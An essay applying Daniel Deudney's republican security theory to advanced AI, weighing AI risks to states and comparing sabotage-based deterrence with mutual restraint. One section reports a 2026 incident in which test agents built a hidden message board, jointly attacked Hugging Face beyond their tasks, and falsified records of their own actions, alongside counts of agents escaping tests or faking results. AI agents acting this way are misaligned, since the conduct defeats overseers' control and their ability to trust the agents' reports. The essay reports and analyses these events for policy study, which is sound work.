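# Applying republican security theory to advanced AI

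## What republican security theory claims

Republican security theory is a body of thought in international relations about the political arrangements people need to be safe from violence. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, set it out in *Bounding Power* (2007), which traces the idea from the city-republics of antiquity to the nuclear age. His central claim is that security requires people to avoid two extremes at once, anarchy and hierarchy. Anarchy is the absence of a common authority over the actors, and it need not be disorderly. Hierarchy is order through subordination to a superior power. He adds that technological change has enlarged the space within which people must avoid both.

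Deudney uses "republic" to mean a political association based on popular sovereignty and mutual limits on power. "Republican" here has nothing to do with the American party. The book's title, *Bounding Power*, plays on two senses of "bounding": the power to do violence keeps leaping upwards, and people have to find ways to limit it.

Deudney wrote against the two schools that dominate his field. Realists study how states compete for security when no authority stands above them. Liberals study trade, institutions and the spread of democracy. He regards both schools as fragments of an older republican tradition. He thinks that when they broke away from it, realists kept its concern with violence and liberals its concern with interdependence, and hardly anyone went on studying the two together.

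### When anarchy becomes intolerable

Deudney uses the term "violence interdependence" for how far, how fast and how severely actors can harm one another. In *Theory Talk #60*, a 2013 interview with Theory Talks, he gives it four degrees: absent, weak, strong and intense. Where it is weak or strong, war remains possible and life may be nasty, but people can survive without a common authority. Deudney calls this condition second anarchy. Where violence interdependence is intense, the lack of a common authority is incompatible with security, and he calls that condition first anarchy.

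The numbering comes from the story of the social contract, as Reilly (2020) explains in *The Long View*. In the state of nature everyone is vulnerable to everyone else, so people form states to protect themselves. The states then face one another with nobody above them, much as the people once did. For a long time this second condition was rarely acute. Takashi Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power*, points to the reason. A restraint on violence can come from the material setting, such as a mountain range or the lack of advanced weapons, or else political actors have to construct it. Once weapons can cross the mountains, the material restraint is gone and people must build a replacement.

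So the case for leaving anarchy always depends on facts about weapons and geography, and anyone who makes it for a new technology has to establish those facts again. This is difficult because the case depends heavily on the distinction between "strong" and "intense", and Deudney offers no measure in the interview for separating them.

### When government becomes the threat

Thomas Hobbes thought that people could escape the state of nature by submitting to a single sovereign. Deudney agrees that a government can end first anarchy. But a government strong enough to suppress everyone else's violence can also turn violence on its own people, and he holds that it may then endanger them as severely as first anarchy did. In an earlier article, *The Philadelphian system* (1995), Deudney cites John Locke, who thought a person worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others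 than under that of 100,000 men acting singly. The commander's followers act together instead of getting in each other's way.

Deudney writes that the two dangers, anarchy and hierarchy, are "fundamentally alike" because neither adequately restrains violence against the human body (quoted in *Deudney: Bounding Power* (2008), a reader's notes on the first chapter). On this view, giving a dangerous technology to one state, or to a world state, would not resolve fears of a race among states, because it would replace one unrestrained power with another.

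### Mutual restraint

Deudney places political orders in a triangle whose corners are anarchy, hierarchy and mutual restraint, whereas writers on international politics often place them on a line between the first two. He coined the word "negarchy" for mutual restraint, an order in which the actors hold binding checks on one another and none is sovereign over the rest. A check is a power to stop something. A veto is a check, and so is a militia that the central government does not command. In the 1995 article, Deudney borrows the American politician John C. Calhoun's distinction between the power of acting and the power of "preventing or arresting action". Calhoun thought a constitutional government needed both.

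Deudney's main historical example is the American union that lasted from 1787 to 1861, when the Civil War ended it. The union had no monopoly of legitimate violence, so it was not a state, but its members had too little autonomy for it to be a system of states.

Hobbes would have called such an order impossible, because he and Jean Bodin, the French theorist of sovereignty, insisted that dividing final authority ruins political order. Deudney answers that final authority in a republic lies with the people, who can divide powers among several bodies without making any of them sovereign. The American union ran on that basis for more than seventy years, which is some evidence against Bodin and Hobbes, though Americans never agreed on which people held the authority. In the years before the Civil War, Calhoun claimed it for the peoples of the separate states, while his opponents claimed it for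 a national majority.

Checks also slow government down, as the framers of 1787 knew. According to the 1995 article, they considered a dual executive modeled on Rome's two consuls but rejected it because an army in the field needs one commander. Though preoccupied with restraint, they left this power undivided because they thought delay would be fatal.

### Technology and the nuclear case

According to Reilly's summary of the book, ancient republics had to stay small, because expansion required strong executives, who became monarchs and then despots. The republics that lasted were in isolated valleys or on islands. Political representation, better transport and communication, and the deliberate balancing of power later allowed much larger republics to survive. But the reach of violence also grew, and by the middle of the nineteenth century industrialised armies threatened to make second anarchy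 in Europe unbearable. Deudney reads Woodrow Wilson's plans for international organisation as the republican response.

Nuclear weapons extend this to the whole planet. In his argument about them, Deudney compares two ways of seeking protection. In what he calls the real-state mode, a state concentrates, mobilises and uses the means of violence. He thinks this works only where violence is scarce and slow. If a state can raise an army faster than its neighbour can march, concentration makes it safer. When destructive power is abundant and arrives within minutes, further concentration puts everybody at greater risk, including the state doing it. Deudney therefore recommends a federal-republican mode, in which states jointly demobilise their forces and slow them down. Arms control then becomes the main source of security, whereas most theorists had treated it as a supplement to deterrence.

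Deudney concludes that states must leave anarchy on a global scale. The publisher's summary of *Bounding Power* uses the phrase "mutually restraining world government", which could be misread as meaning a world state. In the interview, Deudney rules out a world state and describes a compound union of republics, bound together almost entirely by mutual checks. He reasons partly that a union of the whole world would have no foreign enemy, and so no need to centralise all force. He also takes account of theorists of omniviolence, who worry about nuclear weapons in the hands of non-state actors who are hard to deter.

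He is less sure than the conclusion might suggest. In the same interview, he says that nobody has good grounds for estimating how likely nuclear use is or what would follow from it, yet every choice about nuclear weapons depends on such estimates. The warning applies more strongly to advanced AI, which has a shorter record.

### What reviewers object to

Reilly's most detailed objection is that Deudney gives geography too much weight. If islands and secluded valleys produce republics, East Asia should have had some, but Reilly finds none. The Andes are as broken up by mountains as Greece, yet by the sixteenth century they had one of the most centralised states in history. India's terrain is better suited to a single empire than China's, but India's political history looks more like Europe's.

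Deudney's general reply, given in the interview, is that his arguments are practical and do not aim to explain what has happened or predict what will. He starts from fixed human needs, above all safety from violence, and asks which arrangements could meet those needs in a given material setting. The Andean empire does not contradict this approach, because people often fail to get the political order they need. The reply works less well for the historical chapters, where Deudney does explain the disunity of early modern Europe by its geography, and there Reilly's cases count against him. If the theory does not predict, however, showing that states need mutual restraint gives no reason to expect that they will arrive at it.

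Reilly also finds the book strangely indifferent to culture. Deudney thinks procedures can serve the purpose in a modern republic that civic virtue served in an ancient one. Reilly answers that procedures work only when the people who run them are honest and have some public spirit, and that the world is full of failed states with excellent constitutions. An older group of realists had a similar worry about order among states. Scheuerman writes in *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform* that mid-twentieth-century realists were willing to consider even a world state as a long-term goal, provided that reformers first built a "supranational society" cohesive enough to support it. Hans Morgenthau, the best known of them, thought the American founding was a poor guide to what separate nations can do because it took place within a single nation.

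Morgenthau has a point, and Deudney concedes part of it. He allows that the union owed something to its time and place, and he counts ideas and identities among the things a working order requires. One reply to Morgenthau is that the founders themselves did not take a common nation for granted. *The Federalist*, the essays that argued for the constitution, warned of wars between the American states, and a rebellion of debtors in Massachusetts, which the state's militia refused to put down, won support for a stronger union. Fear therefore accounts for at least some of the unity that Morgenthau attributes to nationhood. We can't tell from the American case whether fear alone would be enough between, say, the United States and China.

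Inoguchi asks how the world would reach a global union. Deudney wants to avoid both violence and hierarchy, but the book does not make clear how states would form such a union without a good deal of one or the other. Who would persuade the nuclear powers to give up their weapons? Inoguchi also wonders whether the United States, if it leads the way, will do so as Elizabeth I did in England, by weakening everyone else.

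There are two partial replies, the first of which is constitutional. The American states were very unequal in size, but the large ones accepted a Senate in which each state had the same vote. James Madison defended this as recognizing and preserving the sovereignty that remained with the states. The second reply is that governments and their publics can learn. Deudney recalls in the interview that scientists in the 1950s found radioactive fallout in children's teeth, which alarmed parents, and that the resulting pressure helped produce the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in the ocean and in space. He believes that the later discovery of nuclear winter, the darkening and cooling of the planet by smoke from burning cities, helped end the Cold War. In both cases governments accepted limits after they and their publics had learned that everyone shared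 the danger.

The replies all rely on strong and weak members being exposed to common dangers. The equal vote in the Senate explains how small members can trust a union, but large members agreed to it because they too feared disorder at home and foreign powers. Nuclear fallout also endangers strong states as well as weak ones. A state that believed it was safe from its rivals, or soon would be, would have much less reason to accept a check on its power. Inoguchi's objection is therefore strongest where a new technology seems likely to give one side a decisive lead.

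A last difficulty uses Deudney's own standard. He makes popular sovereignty part of the definition of a republic, and Reilly observes that hardly any exists above the level of the state. Officials in a global union would answer to other officials. Perhaps the publics and legislatures of the member states could do the restraining from below, but then the union would be only as safe as the checks inside its members. (Inoguchi adds that Deudney builds the tradition almost wholly from Western sources and downplays similar ideas elsewhere, which matters for any agreement that Asian states are to regard as theirs.)

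### From the theory to AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, which they often measure in arithmetic operations. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and modify the model. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop more capable ones.

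Deudney has written little about AI. In *Turbo Change* (2018), he argues that technology is disrupting violence, the environment and information at a growing pace, and that institutions adjust too slowly; the abstract does not mention AI. His book *Dark Skies* (2020), which attacks plans to colonise space, lists AI among dangerous technologies, along with genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In a 2020 review of the book, Kenneth Roy objects that somebody will develop all of these technologies because their advantages are so great, unless a totalitarian world government prevents it. He thinks such a government might be slightly better than the dangers it would prevent. Roy's objection presents a choice between anarchy and hierarchy. Deudney's earlier work in effect denies that people must choose between the two, but he has not worked out that argument for AI.

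Applying the theory to AI therefore requires drawing on research into its separate conditions, most of it done for other purposes. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), for example, address relations among states in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Von Knebel (2026) addresses restraint within states in *Tearing at the Seams?*. He argues that modern democracy arose from an unusual set of conditions that may not last, and asks how automation will affect them.

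Deudney's theory is easy to confuse with the republican theory of liberty that Quentin Skinner and Philip Pettit developed, in which people are unfree whenever someone holds unaccountable power over them. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies that theory of liberty to AI and concludes that individuals need ways to hold algorithms and their developers to account. A biased loan decision could fall under the theory of liberty but not under Deudney's, which concerns violence.

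Anyone designing or judging a system of mutual restraint for AI faces seven questions. They are ordered because a wrong answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. Is restraint needed? If AI leaves violence interdependence among states well short of intense, they can live with second anarchy and spare themselves the costs of anything more.
2. Is mutual restraint better than its rivals, such as deterrence or the dominance of one state?
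3. What should the parties limit? They might choose compute, certain uses of AI, or the pace of automated AI research.
4. Can each party see whether the others comply?
5. Will the parties keep their promises, when a few of them hold most of the capability and may expect to gain by cheating?
6. Whom else must the system bind? Companies build frontier AI, rulers may use it against their own people, and small groups can run any model whose weights they obtain.
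7. Who checks the checkers? Inspectors and joint institutions need real powers to do their work, and those powers need limits of their own.

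## Testing whether AI makes anarchy among states intolerable

Deudney distinguishes strong violence interdependence, which states can tolerate, from the intense kind, which they can't, but he gives no rule for telling them apart. A workable rule combines the scale of the harm, its speed, its reach across borders, the number of actors able to inflict it, and the strength of the defence. Scale, speed and reach come from Deudney's definition. The number of actors matters because a government can watch and threaten a few rivals but not thousands. Defence matters because even a very destructive weapon does not make its targets insecure if they can usually stop it.

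Nuclear weapons are an example of an intense score. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave the details on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, and a land-based missile can fly between the United States and Russia or China in under thirty minutes. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but defence against them barely exists. The US government is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

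By this measure, states have lived in first anarchy for decades, as Deudney argues. AI could make their position worse by creating a new means of harm as dangerous by this measure as nuclear weapons, or by weakening the threat of retaliation that has so far discouraged their use.

### Cyberattack

A cyberattack can arrive from another continent within seconds, and many governments and criminal groups can launch one. Scale and defence are harder to assess. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can find software flaws. He thinks an attacker might use such flaws to confuse or delay an enemy's missile-warning systems, though probably not to take them over. Defenders can use the same kind of model to find and patch flaws first, and Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether attackers or defenders will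 gain more.

James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote a chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the military effect could even be mildly peaceful, because commanders who can't tell whether an enemy has got into their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation. This depends on rough equality between the two sides. If one side could clear its own networks of intruders and shut down its rival's sensors and communications, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a while. Fearon does not know whether that is realistic.

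Cyberattacks are also hard to deter, because threats of punishment have little effect on attackers who expect to stay hidden. Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but the victim of a subtle attack may never learn who did it. However, Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide will often have limited effects, and Winter-Levy notes that states have a poor record of using cyber operations to coerce nuclear-armed opponents. So the harm falls well short of the nuclear standard, even if it is frequent.

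### Weapons designed with AI

Fearon guesses that, for conventional weapons, AI will favour the defender. Better sensors and more accurate fire hurt whoever has to cross open ground, usually the attacker. A brilliant design for a drone swarm also has to be funded and built, and troops trained to use it, before it changes a battle. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, worries more about speed. His chapter describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone understands it. In a flash war, AI would shorten the time available for decisions without making any single weapon more destructive.

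Pathogens are a much greater danger. A contagious disease could kill as many people as a war and would cross every border, and vaccines take time to develop, although AI may speed that up too. Fearon worries less about states than about individuals and small groups, because a state that releases a disease must protect its own population from it. A pathogen that harmed only the enemy's people would remove this restraint. Fearon doubts that anyone could easily make one, given human genetic variation and the complexity of immune systems, but he does not rule it out.

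For now, governments have good reason not to use biological weapons, but the danger could grow if more actors were able to make them. Producing an agent in quantity and delivering it have been serious obstacles even for people who knew how to design one, but an agent that spreads by itself would require much less production and delivery.

### Can AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear deterrence depends on the secure second strike, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Lalwani names three ways an attacker could remove this ability: destroy all of the victim's weapons at once, block the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the victim launches.

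Submarines are the hardest targets. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that detects wakes on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites with lasers, which can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. He accepts that satellites give only passing glimpses, so underwater drones would have to track the submarines continuously.

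The dispute over submarines is largely about those drones. Pimpale thinks their main limit is the difficulty of operating autonomously, which AI research could overcome. Winter-Levy points to their short endurance and limited covert communications, which better software alone will not fix, and to the enormous number that a search would need. The navy being hunted can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarine noise underwater. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but it never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike.

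Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges and netting. AI has a better chance of finding these. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and software trained to recognize launchers, partly on pictures of military parades, could greatly shrink the area that an attacker must search and then bombard. But Russia and China can counter this cheaply, and without advanced AI, by hanging nets over roads, building decoys, moving the trucks at night or driving them faster.

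An attack on command systems would aim to stop or delay the order to retaliate. The American network has more than 150 component systems, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible method and the hardest to assess. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered them to fire if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had Perimeter, a system designed to trigger retaliation automatically once it detected the destruction of the national leadership.

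All of this would have to work almost simultaneously and without a rehearsal. If an attacker must destroy 100 targets and has an independent 99 per cent chance against each, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of complete success, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each target. Real failures would not be independent, since one bad sensor network could spoil many shots at once. Fearon's more basic objection is that nobody can test such an operation, so he does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

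Edward Geist, also of RAND, thinks merging the data from all the sensors may be a problem no computer can solve. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Geist's other argument, that AI will help people deceive as well as detect, is easier to accept. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

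Pimpale replies that cost has kept a disarming strike out of reach, and that AI could remove that barrier. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. A state whose AI did most of its engineering might build the interceptor for $100,000, and its rival would then have to spend ten times as much to add a missile as the state would spend to stop it. But this example needs a hundredfold cut in cost, and Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

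His evidence for the tenfold cut is also incomplete. He uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale gives the example of an instrument that satellites use to measure their orientation, which can cost over $100,000 though its physical components may be worth only a few thousand.

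The slow pace of military procurement is a better reason to take the danger seriously. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which began construction in 2020 and should be finished in 2031. The class is meant to serve until late in the century. A paper on international security from OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the twelve submarines had first deployed, the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old rate.

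Nets and decoys take much less time than submarines, and Fearon lists stranger options, such as hiding weapons on the seabed or moving missile submarines into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. A state that keeps watch can probably preserve its deterrent, but it may not know that it needs to. Winter-Levy observes that a country could greatly improve how it analyzes the intelligence it already collects and show no outward sign of it, whereas millions of new ocean sensors would be hard to miss.

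### From a technical lead to decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is more than the ability to carry out a disarming strike. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as a state's ability to get its way "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. To gain one through AI, a state has to get well ahead in AI, turn the lead into usable power before others respond, avoid unacceptable retaliation, and then be willing to impose its will.

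Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a short lead in AI could be enough for military dominance. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that if AI rapidly improves itself, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. He expects the resulting military advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also take the possibility seriously enough to want states to deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

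Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for this. Patell and Guest consider it possible that a small lead would compound into a large one. Events have not settled the question, which depends on how much automated AI research speeds up progress. As Winter-Levy argues, the crux is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, even for a year, the leading state has time to exploit its advantage. He and Lalwani think governments should prepare for that case even if they consider it improbable.

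Most doubters focus on the difficulty of escaping retaliation. Patell and Guest report that a forthcoming manuscript by Coates finds a decisive advantage unlikely, because the attacker would have to meet many demanding technical conditions to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level. How much harm is bearable is a political question. On the classic view of mutual assured destruction, an attacker who destroys 90 per cent of Russia's arsenal has gained nothing useful, since the remainder would still devastate the attacker's country. But American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. AI could tempt leaders who think this way to take risks even if it fell far short of preventing all retaliation.

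Leaders with such an advantage might still not use it. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was, and would stake the country on it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly after 1945 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union, and its technical superiority over the Taliban did not bring it victory. These cases show that leaders may decline to use an advantage and that an advantage may not produce obedience. They would do little to reassure a weaker state, though, because few governments would want their survival to depend on a rival's scruples.

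### Loss of control and the Hugging Face incident

A decisive advantage would benefit whoever held it, but if AI systems escaped human control, every state could lose, including the one that built them. Brundage's chapter explains that developers find it increasingly easy to make systems that can identify what people want, but much harder to make systems that have the goal of doing it. A system with some other goal might copy itself out of its developer's network to pursue that goal without interference.

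In July 2026 a large group of AI agents went well outside their instructions. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software, and had meant to isolate them from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Two staff members from METR, which studies the risks of AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days working at OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents looking for ways to cheat discovered traces of one another in a shared store of software packages and turned the store into a message board.

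About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. On 11 July they began to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 of them took part. They seem mainly to have wanted clues about how the automated scorer worked. Agents recognised that the attack lay outside their tasks and joined in anyway. They also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, which METR found on a small scale in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. (METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.)

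The activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

The Hugging Face attack shows that hundreds of agents can organise an attack that nobody ordered, but it went from one American company to another, so it provides little evidence about attacks across borders. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. The attack was not violence in Deudney's sense, so its scale of harm should score low on the test. It also doesn't show whether agents could keep going while their operators tried to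 stop them.

A similar attack across a border could be dangerous even if it did little damage. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese military network during a crisis, Chinese officials would have to guess whether the US government had sent it.

### Does deterrence already make anarchy bearable?

A realist can accept most of this and still see no need for mutual restraint. States have been able to destroy one another for decades, and the great powers have not fought a nuclear war. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider deterrence a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never entered total war. Fearon explains why economic strength doesn't overcome deterrence. Before nuclear weapons, a conflict between major powers resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Now it resembles an auction in which each side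 bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. North Korea, for example, is much smaller than its enemies but quite secure against invasion. If AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, a country that wins the AI race still cannot conquer its nuclear rivals.

This is a good argument against panic about conquest, but a weaker one for thinking that states are secure. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent each year, the world would still have about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years, so the record since 1945 does not show whether the system is safe or has been lucky.

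The steps states take to preserve deterrence may also make it more dangerous. States that fear for their arsenals will build more warheads, move their launchers faster or let junior officers decide when to fire. Winter-Levy thinks states will still be able to retaliate, but expects each of these measures to raise the risk of accidents or hostility. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that using AI in military decision-making could make major wars more likely. Governments have endorsed the principle that humans must control nuclear launches, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* finds no agreed definitions or means of enforcing it.

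Deterrence also requires an identifiable opponent with something to lose, such as a government with cities to protect. It does little to prevent a laboratory accident, an anonymous release of a pathogen or harm from a group of AI agents acting without instructions. Realists need a different argument for these dangers, perhaps that each state can manage its own laboratories and companies. But a state has no authority over a developer in another country. If that developer's agents broke into the state's networks, the state might have to rely on the developer to find out what had happened.

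### When fear outruns the facts

So far the test has measured what actors can do to one another. But governments act on what they believe others can do, and with AI those beliefs may differ widely from actual capabilities. Mueller's main point is that a leader who thinks a rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike may attack first, even if such a strike is unrealistic. Patell and Guest likewise argue that American AI could provoke preventive action whether or not a decisive advantage is possible. They cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

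AI makes it easy for states to misjudge the balance of power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so rivals are likely to judge the balance differently. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries will take when bringing AI into nuclear operations.

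Sarah Kreps concludes from the same uncertainty that a faster race could be safer, provided it is open enough for governments to follow. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before very capable AI arrives, and that good forecasting systems could later help leaders avoid misreading each other. Brundage answers that speed leads developers to cut corners. Kreps's argument also holds only if outsiders can see roughly how capable the leading systems are. The prototype behind the Hugging Face attack was internal to OpenAI, and rival governments could not have judged its capabilities from the company's public models.

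Perceived and actual danger need different remedies. If a rival wrongly believes that it is about to lose its deterrent, better information might be enough, and a binding limit on AI might be a burdensome way to provide it. But if the danger is real, reassuring the rival will only make it easier to surprise.

### A verdict for each channel

The grades below use Deudney's scale and refer to late 2026. They are judgements, and those for decisive advantage and loss of control are the least certain because they are based on the least evidence.

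| Channel | Scale | Speed | Reach | Actors | Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Serious disruption, mostly repairable | Seconds to days | Global | Many | Contested | Strong |
| AI-designed conventional weapons | Comparable to modern war | Minutes to months | Mostly regional | Many states | Probably favoured | Strong |
| AI-designed pathogens | Up to a pandemic | Weeks | Global | Few, likely to grow | Weak | Strong, could become intense |
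| Erosion of nuclear retaliation | Destruction of cities | Minutes | Intercontinental | Nine states | Very weak against missiles | Already intense; AI is more likely to add accidents and crises than to disarm a careful state |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Subjection of whole states | Months or years | Global | One or two states | Nuclear deterrence, strong so far | Unlikely, but intense if AI progress outruns adaptation; the fear of it is already a danger |
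| Loss of control | Small so far, with no clear ceiling | Hours to days | Global | Every frontier developer | Immature | Weak on the record, could become intense |

AI is therefore making the nuclear first anarchy harder to manage, but it has not created another. It could do so through pathogens and uncontrolled AI systems. Those two dangers threaten even the strongest states, so the leader in AI also has a reason to accept limits. Fear of a decisive advantage gives the leader much less reason to accept them, because it expects to hold that advantage.

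## Comparing mutual restraint with its rivals

States could also limit AI without mutual restraint. A state could threaten to sabotage any foreign AI project it considered a threat. One state, or an alliance of democracies, could get far enough ahead to set the terms for everyone else. Or governments could give a world authority a monopoly on advanced AI.

Sabotage falls near the anarchic end of the familiar spectrum from anarchy to hierarchy, because each state remains its own judge and enforcer. A world authority is at the hierarchical end, and dominance by one state or alliance is close to it, although the weaker states keep their own governments. Mutual restraint does not fall on this spectrum. The four can be compared by asking whether each would stop the harm, what the parties would have to observe, who could abuse the arrangement, and how it would fail.

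### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the version of sabotage that most of the debate is about. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. A state that expects a rival to be first to get superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, fears that the rival will use it to dominate everyone or will lose control of it. Either fear is a reason to disable the rival's project before it is finished. If every state expects such sabotage, none gains much by rushing.

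States would have to act early because they might be unable to retaliate later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to contrast this with nuclear weapons. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy, and a failed strike does damage D to the attacker. Ignoring a fixed cost, striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than D(1 − π)/π. At a 10 per cent chance of success, the prize has to be worth more than nine times the damage, so both sides wait and survive. In the model's AI race, waiting is no longer safe, because a rival that succeeds dominates the state that waited, and a rival that loses control of its system ruins both. The model assumes that the winner's domination is absolute, which is more than the evidence supports, but a government that shared this assumption would be tempted to strike.

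The threats escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state would start with the milder ones to give its rival a chance to back down. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025) gives more specific examples, including hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers, and setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics. To keep the arrangement stable, states would discuss their thresholds, accept inspections and avoid armouring their data centres. Delaney notes that anyone who favours MAIM should also want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people.

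Much of the argument is about whether anyone could tell when a state had gone too far. The proposal's main threshold is fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. Peter Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a developer can approach this threshold in small steps, none big enough to justify an attack. Events support their objection, since according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026, and nobody can say when that became a threat to China.

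Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), of the Center for AI Safety, reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a threat can work without a precise threshold. They point out that American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. They add that if talks fail to make a state's position clear, a small first attack will. But the grid comparison favors their argument, because everybody would notice a national blackout, whereas even a company's own board might not see a rise in the share of its research that AI does.

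A foreign government would also have to be able to monitor a rival's AI development. Data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, which makes them difficult to hide for now, but an outside observer can learn little about the models inside. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for spies to notice and for governments to respond. MIRI cites people who expect the research to move faster.

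Sabotage would probably not stop a determined state for long. Developers who discover tampering can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other and both kept going. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this limit. They want MAIM to give states some years to build something more verifiable, and they think the fear of sabotage will push reluctant governments towards inspections.

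Gaining those years means risking war. The US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Wildeford and Delaney suspect that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than attack an American project. *Against racing to AGI* adds that once developers had learned to resist cyberattacks, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race, and that frightened states would consider sabotage even if nobody had written a theory of it. They are right that the race would frighten states, but a doctrine that makes strikes on data centres acceptable could also serve a state that merely wanted to hold back a commercial competitor, and nobody would have the authority to rule that the competitor's project was harmless.

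Delaney gives rough odds for the American case. He sees a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage works as intended. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to yield, leaving two nuclear powers in an unresolved confrontation.

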